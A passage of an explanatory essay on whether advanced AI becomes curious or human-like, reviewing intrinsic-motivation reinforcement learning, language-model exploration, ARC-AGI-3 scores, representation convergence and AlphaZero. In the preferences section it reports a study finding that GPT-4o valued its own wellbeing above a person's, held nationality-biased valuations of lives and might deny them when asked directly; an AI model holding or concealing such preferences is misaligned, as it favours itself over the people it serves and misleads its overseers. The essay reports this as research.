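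Burda and colleagues also showed how the drive can go wrong. They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random picture. The agent could not learn to predict the random pictures, so each press produced a large error and a large reward. Agents learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly with the television on, although some got there eventually. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

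### Rewards for learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects future AIs to take an interest in humans, had proposed a remedy in 1991. The agent should earn reward for getting better at predicting, however large its errors are. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes his formulation as a measure of how much learning improves the agent's predictive model of the world. In symbols,

r_int = error of the old model − error of the new model

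with both models tested on the same observations.

Suppose an agent can look at a blank wall, a screen of random noise or the inside of a clock. It predicts the wall perfectly. Its error on the screen is always 16. Its error on the clock starts at 16 and halves with each look.

| Reward over four looks | Blank wall | Noisy screen | Clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For surprise | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16, 8, 4, 2 |
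| For progress | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |

After looking once at the screen and the clock, an agent rewarded for surprise always prefers the screen. An agent rewarded for learning progress studies the clock and loses interest once it has little left to learn.

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of compression. Writing down 1,000 coin tosses takes 1,000 bits. If you notice that heads and tails alternate, a rule of perhaps 20 bits can replace the list, and your reward is the 980 bits you saved. You get that reward only once, because after that you already know the rule. A truly random list almost never has a shorter description, so you get no reward however long you study it. Schmidhuber has argued that the same principle explains science, art and humour.

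An agent rewarded for learning progress may give up on a difficult subject it could eventually have mastered, because very slow improvement earns a reward close to zero, just as noise does. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that each existing objective fails in a characteristic way, and suggests that some could make up for one another's limitations. Two machines with different curiosity objectives can therefore behave very differently, with one stuck watching random noise while the other investigates how things work.

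### Letting a search choose the reward

In all these experiments, a person decided that the agent should be curious. A fairer test of whether curiosity arises by itself would select the rewards through a process like evolution, then check whether any of the selected rewards favour exploring.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes such a test, meant to explain why animals seem to be born with a drive to explore. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that it leads to food or comfort. Exploring also keeps its appeal when the food stops coming, which it shouldn't if it were rewarding only because it had led to food.

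Their framework separates fitness from reward. Fitness stands for reproductive success, and the agent never sees it. Reward is the signal that the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one whose owner ends up with the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens over the life of an agent with reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is the agent's fitness, and the maximum is over all the candidate reward functions. One candidate rewards the agent for fitness itself, so the best function can't do worse than that one. Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether another candidate could do better, and what it would reward.

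Their first world was a 6 × 6 grid of four rooms, with boxes in two of its corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners varied from world to world. A closed box always held food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and if the agent didn't eat on the next step, the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step, with new food inside. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and left it satiated for one step.

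The agent learned by keeping a table of how much future reward it expected from each action in each situation. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. These are the best ones they found for agents that lived 10,000 steps:

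| Situation | Best reward function | Best function that rewards only eating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box open and one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box closed and one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |

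The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening a box, even though opening a box doesn't by itself feed the agent. An agent with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. An agent rewarded only for eating tended to stay beside one box until it closed, and it got less food. Too much reward for opening boxes was also harmful, since some reward functions produced agents that opened boxes constantly and didn't stop to eat.

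In a harsher version, the agents lived 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half of their lives. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, but only by giving it a smaller penalty than other hungry states (−0.01 against −0.05). Its agents kept opening the empty boxes, and had already learned to reach and open them when food appeared.

The small negative rewards in the last column also affect exploration. The estimates in the agent's table start near zero, so if every hungry step brings a small penalty, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't. It therefore works through the untried actions and explores efficiently, although it gets no reward for novelty.

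By Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion, a liking for opening boxes is extrinsic, and so not quite curiosity, because the thousandth opening is worth as much as the first. The second experiment came closer to curiosity. Its world had three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent couldn't see it without going there. The agent planned its route using a learned model, but the model treated the current observation as the complete state of the world, so it had no record of which corridors the agent had just checked.

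This time the reward function had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the agent hadn't done recently. Repeating an action in the same place scored 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. Repeating it after 2 steps scored 0.5, and after 100 steps, 0.99. The search could give each part any weight, including zero.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating itself | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
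| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent whose only goal was eating typically found one worm and then got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had found food before, and the next worm never appears there. Moving at random worked far better. The most successful agent gave much more weight to avoiding repetition than to eating, and it ate over 370 times as many worms as the agent whose only goal was eating.

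Singh and colleagues concluded that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. In the box world, the limitation was a short life. A reward only for eating would eventually have led the agents to the best policy if they had lived long enough in unchanging surroundings. In the worm world, the limitation was poor memory. The corridors join only at one end, so an agent that remembered which ones it had checked would need about nine steps per worm and could eat more than 1,100 in a lifetime, without any reward for variety. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar view of human desires. They argued that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, but one that doesn't is helped by also wanting things like food and sex.

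This is probably the most informative result for the argument that intelligence leads to curiosity. It supports the commenter who asked Soares how a mind becomes capable in the first place, since a drive to try things helped agents that couldn't work out what was worth trying. But the drive was useful because the agents were limited. A mind needs it less as its memory and its model of its surroundings improve, so greater intelligence is a poor reason to expect a stronger drive. Any real machine will still have limits, though, and it might keep a drive it no longer needed.

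The worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose which features the rewards could use. Learning progress, for example, wasn't one of them, so the search couldn't have found a reward based on it. The reward for not repeating an action is also closer to restlessness than to curiosity, because the agent earns it even when it knows exactly what will happen.

### Searching for curiosity itself

Other researchers have searched more widely. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes an earlier model by Massimiliano Schembri and colleagues in which simulated robots used evolved intrinsic rewards to learn skills during a "childhood phase". Singh and colleagues had tried nearly every candidate. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the drawback of exhaustive search is that it takes a lot of computing time. According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through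 Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), Scott Niekum and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which evolves a population of small programs that generate rewards.

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Ferran Alet and colleagues hypothesized that curiosity evolved because it exposes young animals to experiences that benefit them over their lifetimes. They wrote a small programming language whose parts included neural networks, memory buffers and ways of comparing new observations with old ones. They then had a computer search tens of thousands of short programs for those that helped an agent explore a simple grid. The search found two previously unpublished designs that did at least as well as the curiosity algorithms designed by people. Both also worked on quite different tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft and making a simulated four-legged robot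 walk.

One of the programs the search found trains a network to guess the agent's action from what it observes, and rewards the agent for moving between situations in which the guesses are very different. No human feeling obviously corresponds to this. The search covered only programs for generating curiosity, so it was bound to return one. But the result also shows that a drive useful in one world can be useful in many others, and that it needn't look much like human curiosity.

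### Exploring without a reward for it

Machines can also learn to explore when nothing rewards them for novelty. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts trained networks on long series of lever-pulling games and small grid worlds. The only rewards were those earned in the games. Since each game lasted for several attempts, trying unknown levers early led to more reward later, and training strengthened the habit.

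The exploration disappeared when Rentschler and Roberts removed the network's memory, or changed the games so often that nothing learned on one attempt helped on the next. These changes removed two of the conditions on Gwern Branwen's list, memory and exploitable novelty.

The result shows that curious behaviour can appear by itself in trained machines when it increases their reward, as decision theory predicts. It is less clear whether they also develop a drive to be curious. The networks may have learned to like new levers or only to estimate when trying one is worthwhile, and their rewards would look the same either way.

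### How language models explore

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people. During this stage, it doesn't select its training text and gets no reward for discovering anything. Anything it learns about exploring comes from human writing or later training.

At first, language models explored little. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4, choose repeatedly between buttons with unknown chances of paying out. In a typical game, the best of five buttons paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. A player who tries each button once has a 40% chance of getting nothing from the best one, and many models dropped it after a bad start and never went back. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it reasoned step by step and outside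 software kept a running summary of how often each button had paid. The summary gave GPT-4 better records, which the agent in the worm world lacked, but no new motive.

Open-ended games require a different kind of exploring. In Little Alchemy 2, players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine them to make new ingredients. Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson compared models with human players of the game in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025). Most of the models discovered fewer ingredients than people did, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, discovered more. People tended to try ingredients they were uncertain about and ones that looked likely to lead to many further combinations. The weaker models relied mainly on uncertainty. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so they are better evidence of what helps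 a model explore than of how well current models explore.

Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. The model tries a maths problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems at least once when both had hundreds of attempts.

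A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training narrows what it tries, so that it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 200 attempts, the original model has a 98% chance of solving the second problem at least once, while the trained model has no chance.

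Mingjie Liu and colleagues dispute that this narrowing always happens. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it could solve problems the original model never solved in any number of attempts. So the narrowing seems to depend on how developers train the model. Still, it is a problem for the idea that better reasoners naturally become more exploratory, because developers who improved a model's reasoning often got a less exploratory model.

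Some researchers have responded by adding curiosity back in. In *CDE* (2025), Runpeng Dai and colleagues gave a model extra reward for answers to which it had assigned a low probability, and for answers whose value differed across several internal estimates. This raised scores on a set of competition maths problems by a modest 3 points or so over the standard method. The bonus, which the researchers had to add deliberately, rewards unusual answers more than learning about the world.

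### ARC-AGI-3

The hardest public test of exploration in 2026 has been ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games at the test's release in March, while every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, rescored the models in April, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

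| Model | Month (2026) | ARC Prize's standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the spring, language models could barely explore an unfamiliar world, but within six months one could do it well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its memory features on, needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels, and about half as many per level on average.

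The scoring gives reason to doubt that the models have become curious. The Decoder explains that, at the release, a model's score on a level was the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared and capped at 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. A model that could finish in 10 but spent another 10 looking around an unnecessary room would get 25%, and finishing in 5 would earn it nothing extra. A player with a strong curiosity drive would therefore tend to lose points, while one that explored only as much as it needed to win would do very well. ARC Prize (2026) says that people find the games fun, so some of the humans' extra moves may have been play.

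The jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's score is also hard to explain by motive, because any wish the model had to explore was presumably just as strong before the jump as after it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the software in the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI ran the same model with its reasoning kept from step to step and its older notes summarised, the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the increase to agents doing best when they remember what they have done.

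Sometimes the careful investigating comes from the software around the model. Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, doesn't let a model act on a guess about the rules until the guess accounts for everything that has happened in the game so far, so any model using it would look like a careful investigator.

Training may account for some of the success too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and suggests that reinforcement learning on similar puzzles could have rewarded exploration and the discovery of rules. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can hardly have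 found them by exploring. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. To test for a wish to explore, someone would need to copy the macaque experiment. They would let a model win a game, leave one room that it hasn't seen and that can't affect its score, and find out whether it will give something up to look inside. Even a model that did so might only be copying what people do in games, since it has been trained on a great deal of human writing about them.

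## Whether language models come to resemble people

Language models learned from what people wrote, so any likeness between them and people might only be copied. But some likenesses are in how models represent the world, and a few of those also appear in networks that learned only from pictures. Others are in the outcomes models choose and the interests stated in their output.

### Measuring whether two networks represent things alike

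A neural network converts each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. You can compare two networks by checking whether inputs that get similar lists in one also get similar lists in the other. Comparing the lists number by number doesn't work, because the fifth number in one network's list has nothing to do with the fifth number in the other's.

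In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to the image models and the captions to the language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the image model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many of them belonged to the ten pictures.

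Suppose the test used only two neighbours instead of ten. For a picture of a lighthouse, the image model's nearest neighbours are a second lighthouse and a factory chimney, while the language model's are that same second lighthouse and a harbour. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the score for that picture is 0.5, and the overall score is the average over all pictures. In the real test, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, and two that agreed on every neighbour would score 1.

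Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher, though the highest score was only 0.16. Among 78 image models, those that could do more tasks also resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who thought that an ideal reality lay behind what we perceive.

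"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to develop similar representations. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to find it. Large networks also tend to settle on simple patterns that fit the data, which leaves them fewer ways to differ.

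Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how a common world could produce a common representation. Imagine a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain assumptions, it ends up representing observations a and b with a similarity, up to a constant, of

log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lightning occurs in 1% of moments, thunder in 1%, and both in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, which gives a similarity of about 5.6. Now suppose one network gets a picture of every event and another gets a word for it. As long as each event has exactly one picture and one word, the probabilities are the same for both networks, so both arrive at 5.6.

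Huh and colleagues measured which colours appear together in photographs and, separately, how language models represent colour words. Both methods arranged colours roughly as people perceive them, with similar colours close together.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. For example, the caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, asking whether words could convey a total solar eclipse, or whether a picture could convey the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also limit their argument to systems that do many things well. A program that predicts protein shapes may share very little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

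### What survived the retests

A score of 0.16 is hard to interpret, and later researchers have disagreed about what it shows. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score higher without being more alike. Some common measures give a positive score even to lists of random numbers, and the score rises as the lists get longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so their best match will be higher by luck alone, just as the highest of ten dice averages 5.8 while a single die averages 3.5.

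To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The trend then mostly disappeared in measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. In one of these, the correlation between similarity and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for a measure of shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models' representations became more alike in which items were near each other, but not in how far apart the items were.

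Some researchers have reported that a wider structure also survives, which they measured using the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this set always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared. The wider structure was therefore mostly the same local agreement measured in another way.

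Even the local agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures. A collection of 1,024 might contain only one other lighthouse, and both networks will pick it because nothing else comes close. A collection of 15 million contains thousands, so the image model can find a lighthouse photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about one with a similar history.

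| Comparison | Pairs | Share of ten nearest neighbours in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image and language model (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| The same two models | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Image and language model, clear captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | Above 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | About 0.5 |

The drop to 0.008 partly reflects a stricter test, since the ten nearest items are a far smaller fraction of 15 million than of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues looked at the nearest 1% in each collection, the agreement stayed steady. But even on the strict test, image models still agreed strongly with each other, and so did language models. So each kind of model arranges the details consistently, but differently from the other kind.

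Koepke and colleagues also found that, among the most recent language models, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer resembled image models more closely. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace much of this to poor captions. When they used careful descriptions written by people, language models that did better on a general-knowledge exam resembled an image model more closely (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models). The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. They found no significant correlation between this resemblance and skill at maths problems, which depend less on knowing what things look like.

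These results are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues used about a thousand pairs at a time, a sample size at which the test detects only coarse agreement. On the evidence so far, capable networks' representations match on broad similarities, such as a lighthouse being more like a harbour than like an animal. It is much less clear whether they will ever match on finer ones, such as which two lighthouses are most alike.

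There is also a philosophical difficulty, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls the disjunction problem. If every wolf in a collection of photographs stands in snow, two networks may group those photographs together perfectly, but the score can't show whether they represent wolves or snow. Researchers have not agreed on what the networks would converge on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

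### From reading a question to answering it

Two minds can also represent a situation similarly and then process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each network at the first layer where a simple test could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' similarity averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

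Much of the similarity may come from the design that the networks share, since untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864 against one another, while trained networks scored 0.612 in the same comparison. The measure is also one of those that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable. Still, the similarity falls so sharply between the question and the answer that it is hard to treat agreement about the question as a sign of agreement about the answer.

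Both stages happen within a single attempt at a problem, well before anything like a choice about what to do with the world. Most of this research also uses still pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied whether networks converge when they predict the effects of actions. Such prediction would be closer to an agent's situation, since an agent has to represent what it could change as well as what exists.

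### Comparing models with people

None of these comparisons includes people. To test whether models sort things the way people do, psychologists can use a game in which players pick the odd one out of three objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes a dataset of 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people and covering 1,854 objects.

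Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected another 4.7 million choices from language models and from multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text. They published the study, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers therefore look for a small set of qualities that predicts the collected choices, and use it to predict the rest.

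Suppose the only qualities are being round and being food. An orange scores 0.8 and 0.9 on them, a football 0.9 and 0, and a banana 0 and 0.9. To get the similarity of two objects, you multiply their scores on each quality and add the results. The similarity is 0.81 for the orange and the banana, 0.72 for the orange and the football, and 0 for the football and the banana. The orange and the banana are the most alike, so the football is the odd one out. Someone who cared more about shape would have rejected the banana, so you can infer from a player's choices which qualities matter to them and how much.

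Du and colleagues needed 66 qualities to describe the models' choices. For people, *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* also uses 66 qualities, including "red", "round" and "animal-related". The models' qualities made sense to human readers and grouped the objects much as people do. They also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to things such as bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations and people's share fundamental similarities but are not identical.

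Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of models trained only on text. The models' ratings were close to people's on features that don't depend on the senses, but matched poorly on those involving sensation and movement. A model might therefore predict how pleasant people find the word "rose" without representing very well what it is like to smell one.

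Models that process pictures do better in some respects. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), Sanders, Dickson and colleagues had such models judge how similar pairs of natural objects were, and found that the main dimensions underlying these judgments corresponded strongly to those that people perceive. But the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that commercial models given eye-clinic tests recognised objects very well and were bad at comparing the lengths of lines. Children who can name objects can usually also see which of two lines is longer. This difference suggests that the models learned some human-like categories in a different way from people.

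### Whether models come to prefer the same things

For evidence about outlook, we need to know what models would choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

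They then tested whether the answers were consistent. Someone who prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a concert ticket and a concert ticket to a parrot has circular preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models produced them in under 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues next gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, to allow for a model that doesn't always give the same answer. The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

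P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the parrot's average is 1 point above the bicycle's and the combined spread is 1, the model will choose the parrot 84% of the time. If the bicycle is in turn 1 point above the ticket, with the same combined spread, it should choose the parrot over the ticket about 98% of the time. The more capable a model was, the better such numbers predicted the choices that the researchers had held back.

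Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' utilities and found that the more capable the models were, the more alike their preferences became, even across developers. This looks like the convergence of outlook that the argument from curiosity needs, though only among machines. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it happens because developers train their models on much of the same text.

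Models can become more like one another without becoming more like people. Some of their preferences do resemble ours. GPT-4o, for example, discounted delayed rewards much as people do, steeply over the first few months and more gradually after that. But its choices also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would endorse either preference, and Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

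It's also unclear whether these are preferences in any ordinary sense. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" might simply predict which answer a thoughtful person would approve of, and it could do that very consistently without wanting anything. One test is whether an outcome that ranks highly also works as a reward. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first repeated the questions with seven newer models and found that their rankings predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices. But it also reports a gap between what the models preferred and what they would act to get. Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer connection in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, where the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time, but those models only had to state a choice, not act on it.

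A model may also rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much they are worth. If it estimates that Ana would pay $40 for a lamp and $25 for a kettle, it should also estimate that she would pay $15 to swap the kettle for the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single set of utilities could faithfully summarise answers of this kind. The models were judging what other people wanted, so this doesn't refute the results about their own choices. But it is a reason not to take a figure like ten lives for one too literally, since that figure depends on amounts as well as the ranking.

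### Professed curiosity

A language model may well say it is curious if you ask, but its developer may have wanted that answer. In 2024, Anthropic described how it trains the character of its Claude models. Claude writes several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a trait such as curiosity, and training then favours the kind of reply that ranked highly. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic lists curiosity among the traits it hopes Claude will have, along with calm, warmth, directness, openness and courage. Anthropic also acknowledges there that Claude's agreement with the constitution is not strong evidence that the constitution is right, because Claude was trained on it.

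Anthropic also looks for signs of what its models like. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, a safety report from May 2025, researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other without a task. The copies nearly always came to discuss consciousness, but they tended to move on to thanking each other without trying to settle any question about it, so these discussions may not show curiosity about their own nature. Many of the conversations ended in spiritual phrases, emoji or blank messages.

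*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) tests whether a model responds to a statement by requesting information, which is a stricter standard than professing interest. For example, after a statement about the social rituals around football matches in Brazil, a reply counts if it includes a question about which traditions are the most popular. A reply that opens with an expression of interest and then describes the singing and dancing doesn't count, because it only gives information the model already has.

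Asking a question isn't proof of curiosity either. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) studies the questions that models ask in public chat logs, and examines whether curious questions tend to be followed by more curious messages from the user. A developer could encourage a model to ask such questions for that reason. Like a waiter asking about a meal, the model might then ask because it is part of the job, whether or not it also wants to know the answer.

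*Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (2025), by Haoyu Wang and colleagues, uses a psychological scale for curiosity to compare language models with people. The models appeared to have a stronger thirst for knowledge than people, but they still made cautious choices when the outcome was uncertain. You would expect roughly this from a system that had learned how curious people describe themselves, but also from a curious person who disliked risk, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the curiosity is fake.

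### How much of the likeness is inherited

Suppose you begin with even odds on whether advanced minds become curious by themselves, and then a language model says it loves learning. If minds do become curious by themselves, you might have expected this with a probability of 95%. But you would have expected it with the same probability if they don't, because the model learned from millions of curious people and its developer rewarded it for sounding like them. The odds are therefore still even.

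If a model trained on text without any trace of curiosity expressed a love of learning, that would be strong evidence that minds naturally become curious. You might expect this with a probability of 60% if minds naturally become curious, and 5% if they don't, so seeing it would move you from even odds to 12 to 1 in favor of natural curiosity. Nobody has trained a capable language model on text like that, and it would be hard to do, since almost everything people write exists because somebody wanted to tell or find out something.

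Human influence can also be subtle. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes image networks with the same design, training pictures and random starting point. Some were trained to match a language model's representations, and others to assign category labels to each picture. The first group came closer to people's judgments of how similar scenes were. The labels may have been poor training targets, since they leave out similarities between categories, such as kitchens and cafés. But language models learn from human writing, so when a network becomes more human-like by learning from one, at least part of the likeness depends on the choice of teacher.

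Networks that learn only from pictures seem less open to this objection. They have no text to copy, so their partial agreement with language models is some evidence that learning about the same world makes models more alike. But people took most of the pictures, and they photograph dogs, weddings and lighthouses much more often than gravel, usually with the interesting thing in the middle. Huh and colleagues also point to the influence of researchers, who often aim, openly or not, to build systems that reason and perform as people do.

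Inherited traits are still real. Someone who loves music because her parents played it every evening does love music, and a model that picked up curiosity from human writing could have a curiosity drive. The confound matters because the argument that intelligence leads to curiosity is about every advanced mind, and traits that models inherit from people can't show what a mind without that inheritance would be like.

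### AlphaZero, which learned without human games

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a partial control. It started with the rules of chess and an untrained network. By playing against itself millions of times, without using any human games, it became far stronger than any person.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players use. They tested whether a simple formula could predict facts about a position, such as which side had more pieces, whether a king was safe or whether a player still had both bishops, from the network's internal numbers at different points in training. For many of these ideas, the predictions were poor early in training and much better later. The relative values the network gave the pieces also came to resemble the ones beginners learn, in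 which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

AlphaZero didn't always discover ideas in the same order as people. Human players opened most games with the king's pawn for centuries before they tried a wider range of first moves, whereas AlphaZero considered many first moves early on and gradually narrowed them down. Finding king safety in the network with a formula doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses it, and the researchers could find only ideas they had thought to look for.

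*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. The researchers searched the network for patterns that rarely came up in human games but that another network could learn from examples. They then gave leading grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions to some, and tested them again on new ones.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The detour left Black with a weakness that White could attack later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster agreed that provoking the pawn was clever. This player found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four after it. The improvement is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

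AlphaZero therefore supports convergence of representations better than language models do. It learned chess without studying human games, yet developed many of the ideas that human players have, apparently because those ideas help anyone trying to win. People could also learn at least some of AlphaZero's ideas that they had missed. But chess is a small domain with exact rules that people invented, and AlphaZero had the same goal as human players. Two minds in the physical world might have different senses and goals, and so find different things worth noticing.

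AlphaZero provides no evidence that human and machine outlooks would converge. DeepMind gave it a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing in its training could make it care about anything else. People play chess for company, for money or because they find it beautiful. AlphaZero learned what people know about the game without acquiring any of these reasons to play. It tried unfamiliar moves only because its designers added random noise and a search rule that favoured moves it had tried less often.

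### What a shared picture of the world implies about values

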